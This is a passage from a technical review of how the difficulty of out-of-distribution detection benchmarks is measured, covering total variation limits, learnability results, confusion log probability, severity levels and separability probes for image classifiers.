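The ceiling matters for text because a person and a language model can write the same sentence, but image datasets with different contents barely overlap. If a careful person could always tell whether a picture shows one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, then the probability of showing one would be 1 in the ID data and 0 in a clean OOD set, so TV would be 1. Some thumbnails are too blurry to tell, but the true TV, and therefore the ceiling, is probably close to 1 for most standard pairs.

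Nobody can check this directly, because TV is very hard to estimate. Two samples of photographs from the same source normally have no image in common, so counting shared images would give a TV of 1 even though the source is the same. Fu and colleagues note that methods which first estimate the two densities depend heavily on a smoothing width and fail when the data have many dimensions. A simple alternative assumes two normal distributions with the same spread and computes the overlap from the difference in means. If the means are equal, the result is complete overlap, however much the spreads actually differ.

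Fu and colleagues instead derive a quickly computed upper limit on the overlap, using the difference between the two samples' means and the difference in how often their points fall in a chosen region. The limit can be loose. For the points 0, 1, 2 and 3, 4, 5 from the earlier examples, it is 0.4 even with the most favourable region, although the true overlap is zero. They use the limit mainly as a detector, by treating a single new input as a dataset of one.

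A detector can perform far worse than the best possible one. In the tests by Urrea-Castaño and colleagues, the energy detector's AUROC was 0.93 with CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, but 0.70 when the two swapped roles. Reversing the scores of the detector trained on CIFAR-10 gives a detector for the swapped pair that also has an AUROC of 0.93. The images in the swapped pair can therefore be separated at least that well, so overlap between the datasets doesn't explain the 0.70. The reversed detector does have an unfair advantage, because its classifier was trained on what are now the OOD classes.

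A visible overlap in a plot can also mislead. *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) tested a classifier of handwritten digits on pictures of clothing, and its four detectors had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.85. The paper reduced each image to two numbers and found that the two datasets overlapped considerably. But the overlap was between these two-number summaries, and few people would confuse the images themselves. Valdenegro-Toro's classifier reached an AUROC of 0.97 on the same kinds of image.

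Reducing an image to features can never increase TV, because any event defined by the features is also an event defined by the images. But it can reduce TV a great deal. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on only three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and used dogs as OOD data. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance, because training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. The relevant ceiling for such a detector is therefore the one set by TV in its feature space.

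To estimate how well a detector could do with a network's features, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both ID and OOD images and is then tested on new ones. The oracle's AUROC for separating ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a difficult set of photographs from other classes, stayed below 0.95 even for the largest network. A non-linear classifier might do better with the same features, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling the shortfall irreducible, but the oracle is still a useful benchmark. The best of six ordinary detectors consistently did worse than the oracle.

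Much of that gap came from not knowing which features to use. When Li and colleagues used OOD data to choose the most useful directions in feature space, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the chosen directions didn't transfer to other OOD data. With one network, the 32 that helped most on ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on textures and on iNaturalist's plants and animals.

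### Equal distance, different winner

An example with a single feature $x$ shows why the right direction matters. Let the ID data follow a standard normal distribution, $N(0, 1)$. One detector uses $x$ as its score, so it treats large positive values as OOD. The other uses $\lvert x \rvert$, so it treats values far from zero on either side as OOD.

The first OOD set is $N(1, 1)$, which differs from the ID data, $N(0, 1)$, only in its mean. The second has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so it differs only in spread. The squared Fréchet distance from the ID data is 1 for both sets.

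On the shifted set, the difference between a random OOD value and a random ID value is normal with mean 1 and variance 2. The AUROC of $x$ is the probability that this difference is positive, which is $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2}) = 0.76$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUROC of $\lvert x \rvert$ is $0.76^2 + 0.24^2 = 0.64$. On the wider set, the AUROC of $x$ is exactly 0.50 by symmetry, and the AUROC of $\lvert x \rvert$ is $(2/\pi)\arctan 2 = 0.70$.

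| OOD data | Squared Fréchet distance | TV | Ceiling on AUROC | AUROC of $x$ | AUROC of $\lvert x \rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Mean −1, standard deviation 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

Test sets at the same Fréchet distance from the training data can therefore differ in both the score a detector gets and which detector scores highest. On each of the first two sets, the highest-scoring detector is also the best possible one, because it ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio.

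Unlike the Fréchet distance, TV and the Wasserstein distance do distinguish the first two sets; the Wasserstein distance is 1 for the first and 0.80 for the second. But the third set in the table is the mirror image of the first, and because the ID data are symmetric about zero, TV, the Wasserstein distance, KID and the Gaussian MMD each give the same value for both. Yet the AUROC of $x$ falls from 0.76 on the first set to 0.24 on the third, where $\lvert x \rvert$ is the better detector. A more refined distance can't solve this, because AUROC depends on the direction of the difference as well as its size. Distance could still predict AUROC reasonably well across real datasets if they tend to differ from the ID data in similar ways, which is an empirical question.

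Knowing the ID distribution perfectly isn't enough either, because ID data supply only one of the two parts of the likelihood ratio. Li and colleagues illustrate this with $N(0, 1)$ as ID data and $N(2, 1)$ as OOD data. Flagging values that are improbable under a perfect model of the ID data amounts to ranking inputs by $\lvert x \rvert$, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Doing the same with a very bad model, centred far to the left of the data, ranks inputs by $x$ and gives 0.92.

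All these limits apply to single inputs. If a batch of ten inputs comes from the same source, their average separates $N(0, 1)$ from $N(1, 1)$ with an AUROC of 0.99. Chakraborty and colleagues make this point in arguing against the claim that machine-written text is undetectable. A TV of 0.1 limits the AUROC to about 0.6 for one text, but the TV between batches approaches 1 exponentially fast as the batches grow.

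Caron and colleagues prove a related result for a test based on the Wasserstein distance. With batches of $m$ inputs, the chance of detecting OOD data approaches 1 if $\sqrt{m}$ times the distance grows without limit, and drops to the false alarm rate if that product shrinks to zero. So when the dataset distance is large, the test can almost certainly detect a big enough OOD batch, even if a detector can't reliably recognise any single input in it.

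### What can be learned from ID data alone

A detector designer usually doesn't know what the OOD data will look like. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can guarantee better-than-chance performance without some assumption about which OOD data are relevant. The mirrored set above illustrates why, since the OOD data could lie in whatever region a detector treats as familiar.

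Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked which assumptions would be enough to make OOD detection learnable. Their definition uses a collection of possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions. An algorithm is given labelled ID data from one pair and must produce a rule that classifies ID inputs and flags OOD ones. Detection is learnable if, for every pair in the collection, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error any available rule could achieve as the training data grow.

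Overlap generally makes this impossible, partly because the best rule depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and OOD inputs from 0.2 to 1.2. If 10% of incoming inputs are OOD, the best rule accepts everything up to 1 and is wrong on 8% of inputs. If 90% are OOD, the best rule flags everything above 0.2 and is again wrong on 8%, while the first rule would be wrong on 72%. ID training data contain no information about which case applies. The formal theorem also requires the available rules to include one that makes no errors on ID inputs and one, possibly different, that makes none on OOD inputs.

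AUROC ignores that proportion, but *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for it. The normal distributions above show why. An algorithm trained on $N(0, 1)$ gets the same training data whether the OOD set is shifted or wider, so it must produce the same ranking for both, and no single ranking is best for both.

Even when the training and out-of-distribution distributions don't overlap, a good detector may not be learnable. For detectors built on standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues showed that detection is learnable for all non-overlapping pairs of distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but this helps little in practice, because there are $256^{3072}$ possible CIFAR-sized images and the network must be large enough to represent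 almost any rule over them.

The results are more encouraging for far-OOD data, which Fang and colleagues define by a minimum gap between every possible ID input and every possible OOD input. Detection is learnable when this gap exists and some further conditions hold, and the nearest-neighbour detector is one method that works. Fang and colleagues suspect that some near-OOD tasks involve overlap between ID and OOD data and may not be learnable, and they conclude that no detector will work in every setting.

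Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found this view too pessimistic to explain why detectors often do well in practice. They distinguish a stricter standard, under which a single amount of training data must be enough for every pair in the collection, from a looser one that lets the amount depend on the pair. All their results assume that the ID and OOD data don't overlap.

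| Further assumption | Looser standard | Stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| A gap of known minimum size | Learnable | Learnable if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| A smooth ID or OOD density, with known smoothness | Learnable | Learnable if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| A convex ID region (no dents or holes), in two or more dimensions | Not learnable | Not learnable |
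| A convex ID region and a continuous ID distribution | Learnable | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |

The counterexample in the first row also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever a perfect rule exists and the family of rules is simple enough. Each rule in this family accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. The family is very simple, but no finite sample of ID data can reveal which number to exclude.

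When the gap between the ID and OOD regions is known, a detector can accept any input whose distance to the nearest training example is less than the gap, and flag everything else. It never accepts an OOD input, and it wrongly flags fewer ID inputs as the training data grow. Detection is possible for a similar reason when the two regions touch but the densities are smooth. A smooth density falls gradually to zero at the border of its region, so little of the data can lie near that border.

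Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because real benchmarks have helpful properties of this kind. Their example of a separated pair is ImageNet and ImageNet-O, a set of photographs from other classes. Their suggestion is plausible, but they didn't measure the separation.

The commonly used Fréchet, MMD and Wasserstein distances also cannot confirm that the gap these theorems require exists, because they summarise whole datasets, while the gap is the smallest distance between any possible ID input and any possible OOD input. Suppose 1% of a very distant OOD set consists of ID images included by mistake. The gap is then zero and the guarantee no longer applies, but the Fréchet distance is still large, and an otherwise perfect detector's AUROC falls only from 1 to 0.995.

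## Measures of difficulty read off a classifier

Most of the distances described so far compare two datasets without regard to the classifier that a detector relies on. Some researchers instead measure difficulty by how a trained classifier treats the OOD data, for instance by how readily it mistakes them for ID classes. Such measures can reflect what is hard for that classifier, but they may come close to repeating the detector's own result.

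### Confusion log probability

The confusion log probability (CLP) comes from Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They wanted a measure of visual similarity, and they thought that an MMD computed on raw pixels could identify only nearly identical images. CLP takes two labelled datasets, one ID and one OOD:

1. Train several classifiers on both datasets together, so that each learns to recognise all the ID classes and all the OOD classes.
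2. Run this ensemble on OOD test images that it has not seen, and average the probabilities that its members give to each class.
3. For each image, add up the average probabilities of the ID classes.
4. Average these totals over all the images and take the logarithm.

If $p_j(k \mid x)$ is the probability that classifier $j$ of $N$ gives to class $k$ for image $x$, and $D$ is the set of OOD test images, then

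$$c_k(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j(k \mid x), \qquad \text{CLP} = \log\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{k \in \text{ID}} c_k(x)\right)$$

An average total of 10% gives a CLP of −2.3, and 0.01% gives −9.2. CLP is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean nearer OOD data.

The ensemble must therefore be trained on OOD data as well as ID data. A classifier trained only on the ID classes would assign them a total probability of 1 for every image, so CLP would always be zero. Winkens and colleagues trained a single ensemble of five networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, photographs of places and random noise, which together have 486 classes. The detector they tested used a separate network trained only on ID data.

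Their own method trains that network contrastively, bringing two altered copies of the same image together in feature space and pushing different images apart. The network therefore retains details that it doesn't need to tell the classes apart. They combined contrastive training with label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence, and used a version of the Mahalanobis detector. The table shows the range of CLP across the classes of each OOD set, and the AUROC with ordinary training and with theirs.

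| ID data | OOD data | CLP range | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | −7.4 to −0.8 | 0.813 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | −12.3 to −7.6 | 0.962 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places | −13.1 to −4.0 | 0.820 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | −15.7 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6 | 0.639 | 0.783 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | −8.6 to −6.4 | 0.878 | 0.956 |
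| CIFAR-100 | Places | −12.1 to −4.4 | 0.518 | 0.820 |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise | −15.1 | 0.539 | 0.999 |

With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, contrastive training helped most on the nearest images, raising the AUROC by 0.18 for those with a CLP between −5 and 0. Leopards, for example, have a CLP of −1.93, which means that the ensemble gave them a 15% probability of belonging to a CIFAR-10 class such as cat or dog. Oak trees have a CLP of −5.34, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5%.

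Winkens and colleagues conclude that their method especially improves near-OOD detection, but their results with CIFAR-100 as ID data don't fit this. AUROC rose by 0.14 on CIFAR-10, the nearest test set, by 0.30 on places, and by 0.46 on noise, the furthest.

The noise result also shows CLP's main weakness. The ordinary detector did barely better than chance, although a CLP of −15.1 should indicate a very easy task. CLP measures how well a classifier can separate the two datasets after training on both, whereas a detector uses only ID data.

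Unlike the MMD or the Fréchet distance, CLP can give different values when the two datasets swap roles. But for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it seems to get the order of difficulty wrong. According to its published confusion matrix, the ensemble gave CIFAR-100 images a probability of about 9% of belonging to CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10 images a probability of about 1.5% of belonging to CIFAR-100. The CLP is therefore roughly −2.4 with CIFAR-10 as ID data and −4.2 with CIFAR-100 as ID data. Detection should then be easier with CIFAR-100 as ID data, but the AUROC was lower in that case with both kinds of training.

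CLP also requires labelled OOD data, and adding a dataset from outside the original collection means training a new ensemble. For far-OOD sets, it compares very small probabilities, since scores of −12 and −15 correspond to 0.0006% and 0.00003%. Winkens and colleagues acknowledge that the order of these sets is only as reliable as the ensemble's calibration. When they used the ensemble's confusions to group all the classes by similarity, oranges and apples ended up closer to house numbers than to the other CIFAR classes.

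### A line between near and far at 6.5

CLP is a continuous measure, but Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022), in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, used it to sort dataset pairs into groups. They computed a range of CLPs for each pair and called the pair far-OOD if both ends of the range were "above 6.5", near-OOD if both were below, and mixed if the range included 6.5. All their CLPs are negative, so this rule, read literally, would make every pair near-OOD. They must mean the absolute value, which puts far-OOD pairs below −6.5. They chose this threshold by hand to separate their datasets.

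Nobody should apply this line to CLPs from the earlier paper, because the two papers calculate different things. Winkens and colleagues add up the probabilities of all ID classes and report a range over OOD classes. Keshtmand and colleagues leave out the sum and report a range over ID classes:

$$\text{CLP}_k = \log\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} c_k(x)\right)$$

This version depends on the number of ID classes. If the ensemble spreads a given total probability evenly over the classes, each class's CLP is lower than the CLP of the total by 2.3 with 10 classes and by 4.6 with 100.

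The effect is large enough to change the labels. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the range is −7.74 to −4.94, so the pair counts as mixed. Summing over the 100 classes would give a CLP between about −3.1 and −0.3, which would count as near by any reasonable standard.

Keshtmand and colleagues also don't always follow their own rule. CIFAR-10 against house numbers has a range of −7.25 to −6.27, which spans the cutoff between near- and far-OOD, but they discuss it as far-OOD. It is one of only two pairs of colour datasets behind their conclusion that contrastive training without class labels can compete with supervised training on far-OOD data.

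### Severity levels

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, measured difficulty with the same classifier they were testing. Their ID data are the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and their OOD data come from ImageNet-21k, the much larger collection that contains those classes. They removed classes that overlap in meaning with ID classes. For example, they removed "bear" because "brown bear" is an ID class. They kept the viceroy butterfly, which looks almost exactly like the monarch butterfly, an ID class, but is a different species.

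They then built a separate set of tests for each classifier:

1. Take 200 images of each OOD class, 150 for estimating difficulty and 50 for the test.
2. Compute the classifier's average confidence on the 150 images. This is the severity score of the class.
3. Sort the OOD classes from the lowest severity score to the highest.
4. Slide a window of 1,000 classes along the sorted list, so that each position of the window gives a group of classes.
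5. Pick the groups at the 0th, 10th, 20th and so on up to the 100th percentile. These are severity levels 0 to 10.
6. Compute the AUROC at each level, using the 50 test images of each class in the group.

The severity score of an OOD class $y$ is

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{x} \kappa(x)$$

where the sum runs over the 150 estimation images and $\kappa$ is the confidence function, normally the maximum softmax probability. A class is hard if the classifier is confident about its images, because the detector then takes them for ID data.

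*Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022), which described the procedure earlier, reports 12,563 usable OOD classes, which give 11,564 window positions. Neighbouring levels start about 1,156 classes apart, so no class belongs to two levels of the same classifier.

Galil and colleagues applied this to 525 classifiers. AUROC fell for all of them as severity rose, and was close to chance at level 10. The classifiers mostly rank similarly across levels, with rank correlations of at least 0.85 between any two levels from 1 to 8. Galil and colleagues conclude that a few levels are usually enough for choosing a model. However, the correlation between levels 0 and 10 is only 0.38, so a classifier that does well on the easiest OOD classes may do poorly on the hardest.

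Most OOD classes appeared at every level for at least one classifier, and Galil and colleagues infer from this that OOD hardness is "usually subjective". This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because with 525 classifiers, a single unusual one is enough to put a class at an unexpected level. Some classes, including the viceroy, were at level 10 for most or all classifiers.

### Metrics for choosing OOD training data

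Some detectors learn from examples of OOD data, as in outlier exposure, and the choice of examples greatly affects how well they detect other OOD data. In *Toward Metrics for Differentiating Out-of-Distribution Sets*, Abbasi, Shui and colleagues (2019) wanted to choose a good set of examples without training a detector on every candidate set. They proposed that the OOD examples should surround the ID data, so that the detector learns a complete boundary.

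Their three metrics need an ordinary classifier trained on ID data, the ID training images, and a sample of unlabelled OOD images.

**Softmax entropy** measures how evenly the classifier spreads the OOD images over the ID classes. If $p_k$ is the share of OOD images that it assigns to class $k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

With ten classes, the entropy reaches its maximum of 2.30 when the classifier spreads the images evenly across them. If the classifier puts half the images in one class and half in another, the entropy is 0.69.

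**Coverage ratio** measures how much of the ID data has OOD images nearby. It is the share of ID images that are among the $k$ nearest ID images to at least one OOD image in the classifier's feature space. The experiments use $k = 4$.

**Coverage distance** is the average distance from an OOD image to those $k$ nearest ID images.

The earlier example with ID points 0, 1 and 2 and OOD points 3, 4 and 5 shows how the coverage ratio and coverage distance differ. With $k = 1$, the nearest ID point to every OOD point is 2, so the coverage ratio is 1/3. The distances are 1, 2 and 3, so the coverage distance is 2. Moving the OOD points to 10, 11 and 12 raises the coverage distance to 9 but leaves the ratio at 1/3. The coverage ratio therefore doesn't measure how far away the OOD data are.

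Abbasi and colleagues look for a candidate OOD set with high entropy and a high coverage ratio, and give coverage distance less weight. For CIFAR-10, their metrics favoured CIFAR-100, without its overlapping classes, and ranked house numbers last. For each candidate, they trained a classifier with an extra "reject" class. The classifier trained with CIFAR-100 rejected 85% of OOD images on average, compared with only 21% for the one trained with house numbers. However, the first classifier also rejected nearly 6% of CIFAR-10 test images.

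The results were less clear for a second kind of detector, a classifier trained to be uncertain about OOD examples. Training with CIFAR-100 gave the lowest average FPR95 (26%, against 34% for Tiny ImageNet), but training with Tiny ImageNet gave the highest average AUROC (0.939, against 0.930 for CIFAR-100). Each average leaves out the set used for training, so the averages cover different test sets, and the 0.009 gap in AUROC means little. The metrics seem useful for identifying poor training sets, but these results don't show that they are useful for choosing the best of several good ones.

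These measures would capture test difficulty poorly. If an OOD set contained only sports cars and a CIFAR-10 classifier labelled them all "automobile", the softmax entropy would be zero, even though the set could be very hard to detect. Coverage distance is closer to a dataset distance and resembles an average score from the nearest-neighbour detector.

### Semantic difference space

Whether a classifier can detect some OOD data at all may depend on which distinctions it has learned. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, tried to make this precise. In their simplest case, each of $k$ ID classes is a round Gaussian cloud with its own centre $\mu_i$, and the classifier is linear. The semantic difference space contains every direction in which the class centres differ:

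$$S = \operatorname{span}(\mu_1 - \mu_2,\ \dots,\ \mu_{k-1} - \mu_k)$$

Suppose there are two classes, centred at (2, 2) and (−2, 2). They differ only horizontally, so the vertical coordinate carries no information about the class. Standard training penalises large weights, and since a weight on the vertical coordinate doesn't help classification, the penalty shrinks it towards zero. The classifier then produces the same outputs for any two clouds of points that differ only vertically. A detector that uses only those outputs can't distinguish the clouds, no matter how far apart they are.

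The proof assumes balanced classes and a condition on the signs of the weights that Long and colleagues find plausible but don't derive. They checked the result on four-dimensional artificial data. Three detectors had AUROCs of about 0.50 when the OOD data shifted only outside the semantic difference space, and 0.73 to 0.80 when the data also shifted within it. They describe their extension to non-linear networks as conceptual. It assumes, among other things, that the input features are independent, which isn't true of images.

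Long and colleagues trained one network on 100 dog breeds as separate classes, and another with the same breeds merged into a single class, "dog", alongside 99 classes of other things. They then tested 15 detectors on telling the 100 familiar breeds from 26 new ones. Every AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.53 with the merged class, while all but one were between 0.69 and 0.77 with separate breeds. The test images were the same in both cases, so a distance computed with a fixed encoder would also be the same, even though detection was close to chance with one network and mostly well above it with the other.

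Real networks do retain some information that their outputs don't use. In another experiment, Long and colleagues trained a network to recognise objects in five visual styles and used a sixth style, clip art, as OOD data. Maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.53, but the nearest-neighbour detector, which uses the features, reached 0.74.

### The OOD Separability Probe

The OOD Separability Probe therefore measures how well the features separate the two datasets. Like the "oracle" of Li and colleagues, the probe is a linear classifier trained on the features of both datasets, in this case half of the OOD images and an equal number of ID images. If $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector of an image and $g$ is the probe's output, the separability is the probe's AUROC:

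$$P\big(g(\phi(x_{\text{OOD}})) > g(\phi(x_{\text{ID}}))\big)$$

Long and colleagues consider a test too easy if this value is very high. If it is very low, they suspect that the OOD images don't differ from the ID images in any way the classifier has learned to detect. The table shows their results for five of eight OOD sets, with ImageNet as ID data. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. NINCO and SSB-hard contain photographs from classes outside ImageNet, and ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs of the same 1,000 classes.

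| OOD data | Probe, ResNet-50 | Ten detectors, ResNet-50 | Probe, ViT-B/16 | Ten detectors, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 0.998 | 0.84 to 0.98 | 0.997 | 0.42 to 0.96 |
| Textures | 0.993 | 0.83 to 0.98 | 0.984 | 0.45 to 0.91 |
| SSB-hard | 0.968 | 0.64 to 0.77 | 0.963 | 0.43 to 0.73 |
| NINCO | 0.936 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 0.966 | 0.36 to 0.88 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.665 | 0.55 to 0.59 | 0.624 | 0.46 to 0.59 |

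Long and colleagues conclude that the choice of OOD data matters more than the choice of detector. For ResNet-50 this is clearly right. The AUROC averaged over the ten detectors ranges from 0.58 on ImageNet-V2 to 0.91 on iNaturalist, a difference of 0.33. The best and worst detectors differ by only 0.07 in AUROC averaged over the eight OOD sets.

Their own results for the vision transformer show the opposite, with a spread of 0.21 between OOD sets and 0.39 between detectors. This is largely due to GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients, and ASH, which alters its activations. Both perform at about chance or worse on average on this network. Without them, the spread is 0.27 between OOD sets and 0.21 between detectors. The finding therefore holds when all the detectors work reasonably well on the network, but a bad choice of detector can matter more than the choice of test set.

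High separability doesn't guarantee good detection either. On ResNet-50, SSB-hard is more separable than NINCO, but the best detector scores 0.77 on SSB-hard and 0.85 on NINCO. Long and colleagues interpret the gap between the probe and the detectors on SSB-hard as a sign that detectors could improve a lot. This is too optimistic because the probe, unlike the detectors, learns from OOD examples. Li and colleagues found that the most useful features differ between OOD sets, so a detector trained only on ID data may be unable to find them.

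The exact value also depends on the probe. When Long and colleagues trained it on 10% of the OOD images instead of 50%, the separability of ImageNet-V2 fell from 0.665 to 0.605. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised all the values slightly. They report that this left the order of the OOD sets unchanged, but in their figures SSB-hard and OpenImage-O, another set of photographs, swap places.

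*MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, uses the same kind of gap to find out why detection fails. If a probe's AUROC is below 0.55, the encoder is the bottleneck, because the features contain almost nothing for a detector to use. If it is at least 0.55 and exceeds the average AUROC of 15 detectors by at least 0.05, the detectors are the bottleneck. To check that a probe hasn't just memorised its training data, the benchmark compares it with probes trained on 100 random shufflings of the labels. The diagnosis depends on how the gap is defined, and under a stricter definition the detectors no longer count as the bottleneck in either of the two tasks where they had.

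### The circularity objection

Severity levels are the most open to the charge of circularity, because the severity score averages the same confidence that the detector uses to rank images. The ID images are the same at every level, so a group of OOD images with higher average confidence will nearly always have a lower AUROC. Using separate images for the estimate and the test keeps images from counting twice, but it doesn't make severity and AUROC independent. The fall in AUROC from level 0 to level 10 is therefore close to inevitable, and it isn't evidence that some independent property of the OOD data makes detection hard.

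A second problem is that the test differs for each classifier. Galil and colleagues also rebuild the levels for each confidence function, so even two detectors on the same classifier are tested on different images. In the OpenOOD v1.5 paper, Zhang and colleagues object that the easiest group for maximum softmax probability and the easiest group for ASH would contain different OOD samples, which they think makes the comparison "ambiguous".

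Galil and colleagues had good reason not to use one fixed set of hard images. An earlier test set, ImageNet-O, consists of images that were hard to detect with one classifier, ResNet-50. All the other classifiers in their study did better on it than ResNet-50, mainly because of how the images had been chosen.

They answer the objection by saying that percentile levels still allow a fair comparison, because each classifier is tested on what is hard for it. For level 10, they also prove that the comparison carries over to identical images. Suppose classifier A does better on its own hardest group than classifier B does on its own. By definition, A does at least as well on B's hardest group as on its own hardest group, so A also beats B when both are tested on B's hardest group. A mirrored argument applies to level 0, but there is none for the nine levels in between.

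Even at the extremes, the proof has a gap because it assumes that the group with the highest average confidence also has the lowest AUROC, which is usually but not always true. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.8 on every ID image. On one OOD class, its confidence is 1.0 for half the images and 0.2 for the rest, so the severity score is 0.6 and the AUROC is 0.5. On another, its confidence is always 0.7, so the severity score rises to 0.7 but the AUROC is 1. The severity score also depends on the scale of the confidence function. Squaring every confidence preserves the ranking of images, and therefore all AUROCs, but it can change which class has the higher average.

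The more general part of the reply is sound, within limits. The OOD classes for every classifier come from the same pool, so comparing classifiers at level 5 compares how each does on classes that are moderately hard for it. This describes how performance varies across the pool, but it can't show which classifier is better on any particular OOD data. If one classifier detects boats well and birds badly, and another does the reverse, their results at each level could be identical, even though a user who expects boats should prefer the first.

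The other measures are less circular. CLP comes from classifiers that are not under test, so it gives every detector the same groups of images. The OOD Separability Probe uses the features of the network under test, so a network with poor features can have both low separability and a low AUROC for the same reason. But its value is the same for every detector on that network, and the test images don't change. A measure from outside the detector is therefore safer for comparing detectors, while severity levels are better for finding where a single classifier fails.

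## Separating difference in meaning from difference in appearance

A photograph of an unknown animal and a sketch of a familiar one can lie equally far from a classifier's training photographs, but only the first shows a new class. Suppose a feature space has two features, one for what an image depicts and one for its style, and the ID images centre on (0, 0). If photographs of unknown animals centre on (3, 0) and sketches of familiar ones on (0, 3), both with the same spread as the ID images, the squared Fréchet distance from the ID images is 9 in each case. A researcher can't tell from this distance alone whether a good detector should flag the images.

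By the usual convention, a detector should flag only the unknown animals. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining classifiers into one detector, treats covariate-shifted inputs as ID because the classifier should be able to handle them. Other researchers count an input as OOD if the classifier misclassifies it, which would include some of the sketches.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tested how detectors respond to differences in content and in appearance when the images are equally far from the training data. For differences in content, they collected 31,807 photographs from 637 classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. All came from the larger collection that ImageNet itself comes from, so that they would hardly differ from ImageNet in appearance. For differences in appearance, they used ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes. They then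 grouped the images in each set by their distance to the nearest ImageNet image, using a network trained without labels on another collection.

At similar distances, recent detectors such as energy had a higher AUROC on the renditions than on the new classes, so they flagged the images they were supposed to accept more readily than the ones they were supposed to reject. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich did not change the classifier's answer, but it lowered the photograph's ranking by 38% with one detector and 40% with another.

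The distinction also matters for training. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure helped a CIFAR-10 network detect most kinds of semantic shift but could make it much worse at classifying familiar objects under covariate shift.

What counts as a new class isn't always clear. Yang and colleagues point out that a classifier trained to separate dogs from vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat could then count as either a new class or an unusual example of a known one.

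### Near-OOD and shifted images

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, criticized standard OOD sets for differing from the training data in arbitrary ways. Researchers choose these sets by convention, and nothing guarantees that a good result on CIFAR-10 against house numbers will carry over to real use. They also thought "near" and "far" were poorly defined without a measure that is independent of the model. The usual pairs had also become too easy. A vision transformer already had an AUROC of about 0.96 with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, and over 0.995 with CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD.

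They proposed defining the categories by two kinds of similarity to the training data. Perceptual similarity is how alike the images look, and semantic similarity is how alike the things in them are.

| | Perceptually similar | Perceptually different |
|---|---|---|
| Semantically similar | ID | Shifted |
| Semantically different | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |

Near and far mean much the same here as in OpenOOD's first version, but Mukhoti and colleagues also measure each kind of similarity. For perceptual similarity, they use LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which is known to agree well with human judgement. It runs two images through a trained network and compares the activations layer by layer:

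$$L_{\text{LPIPS}}(x_1, x_2) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\,\lVert f^l(x_1) - f^l(x_2) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $f^l(x)$ is the output of layer $l$, a grid of $H_l \times W_l$ positions. A low value means that the images look alike.

For semantic similarity, they train an ensemble of $T$ classifiers on the ID data and measure how much its members disagree about an image. If $p_t$ is the vector of class probabilities from classifier $t$, $\bar p$ is the average of these vectors and $H$ is entropy, the measure is

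$$L_{\text{MI}}(x) = H[\bar p] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H[p_t]$$

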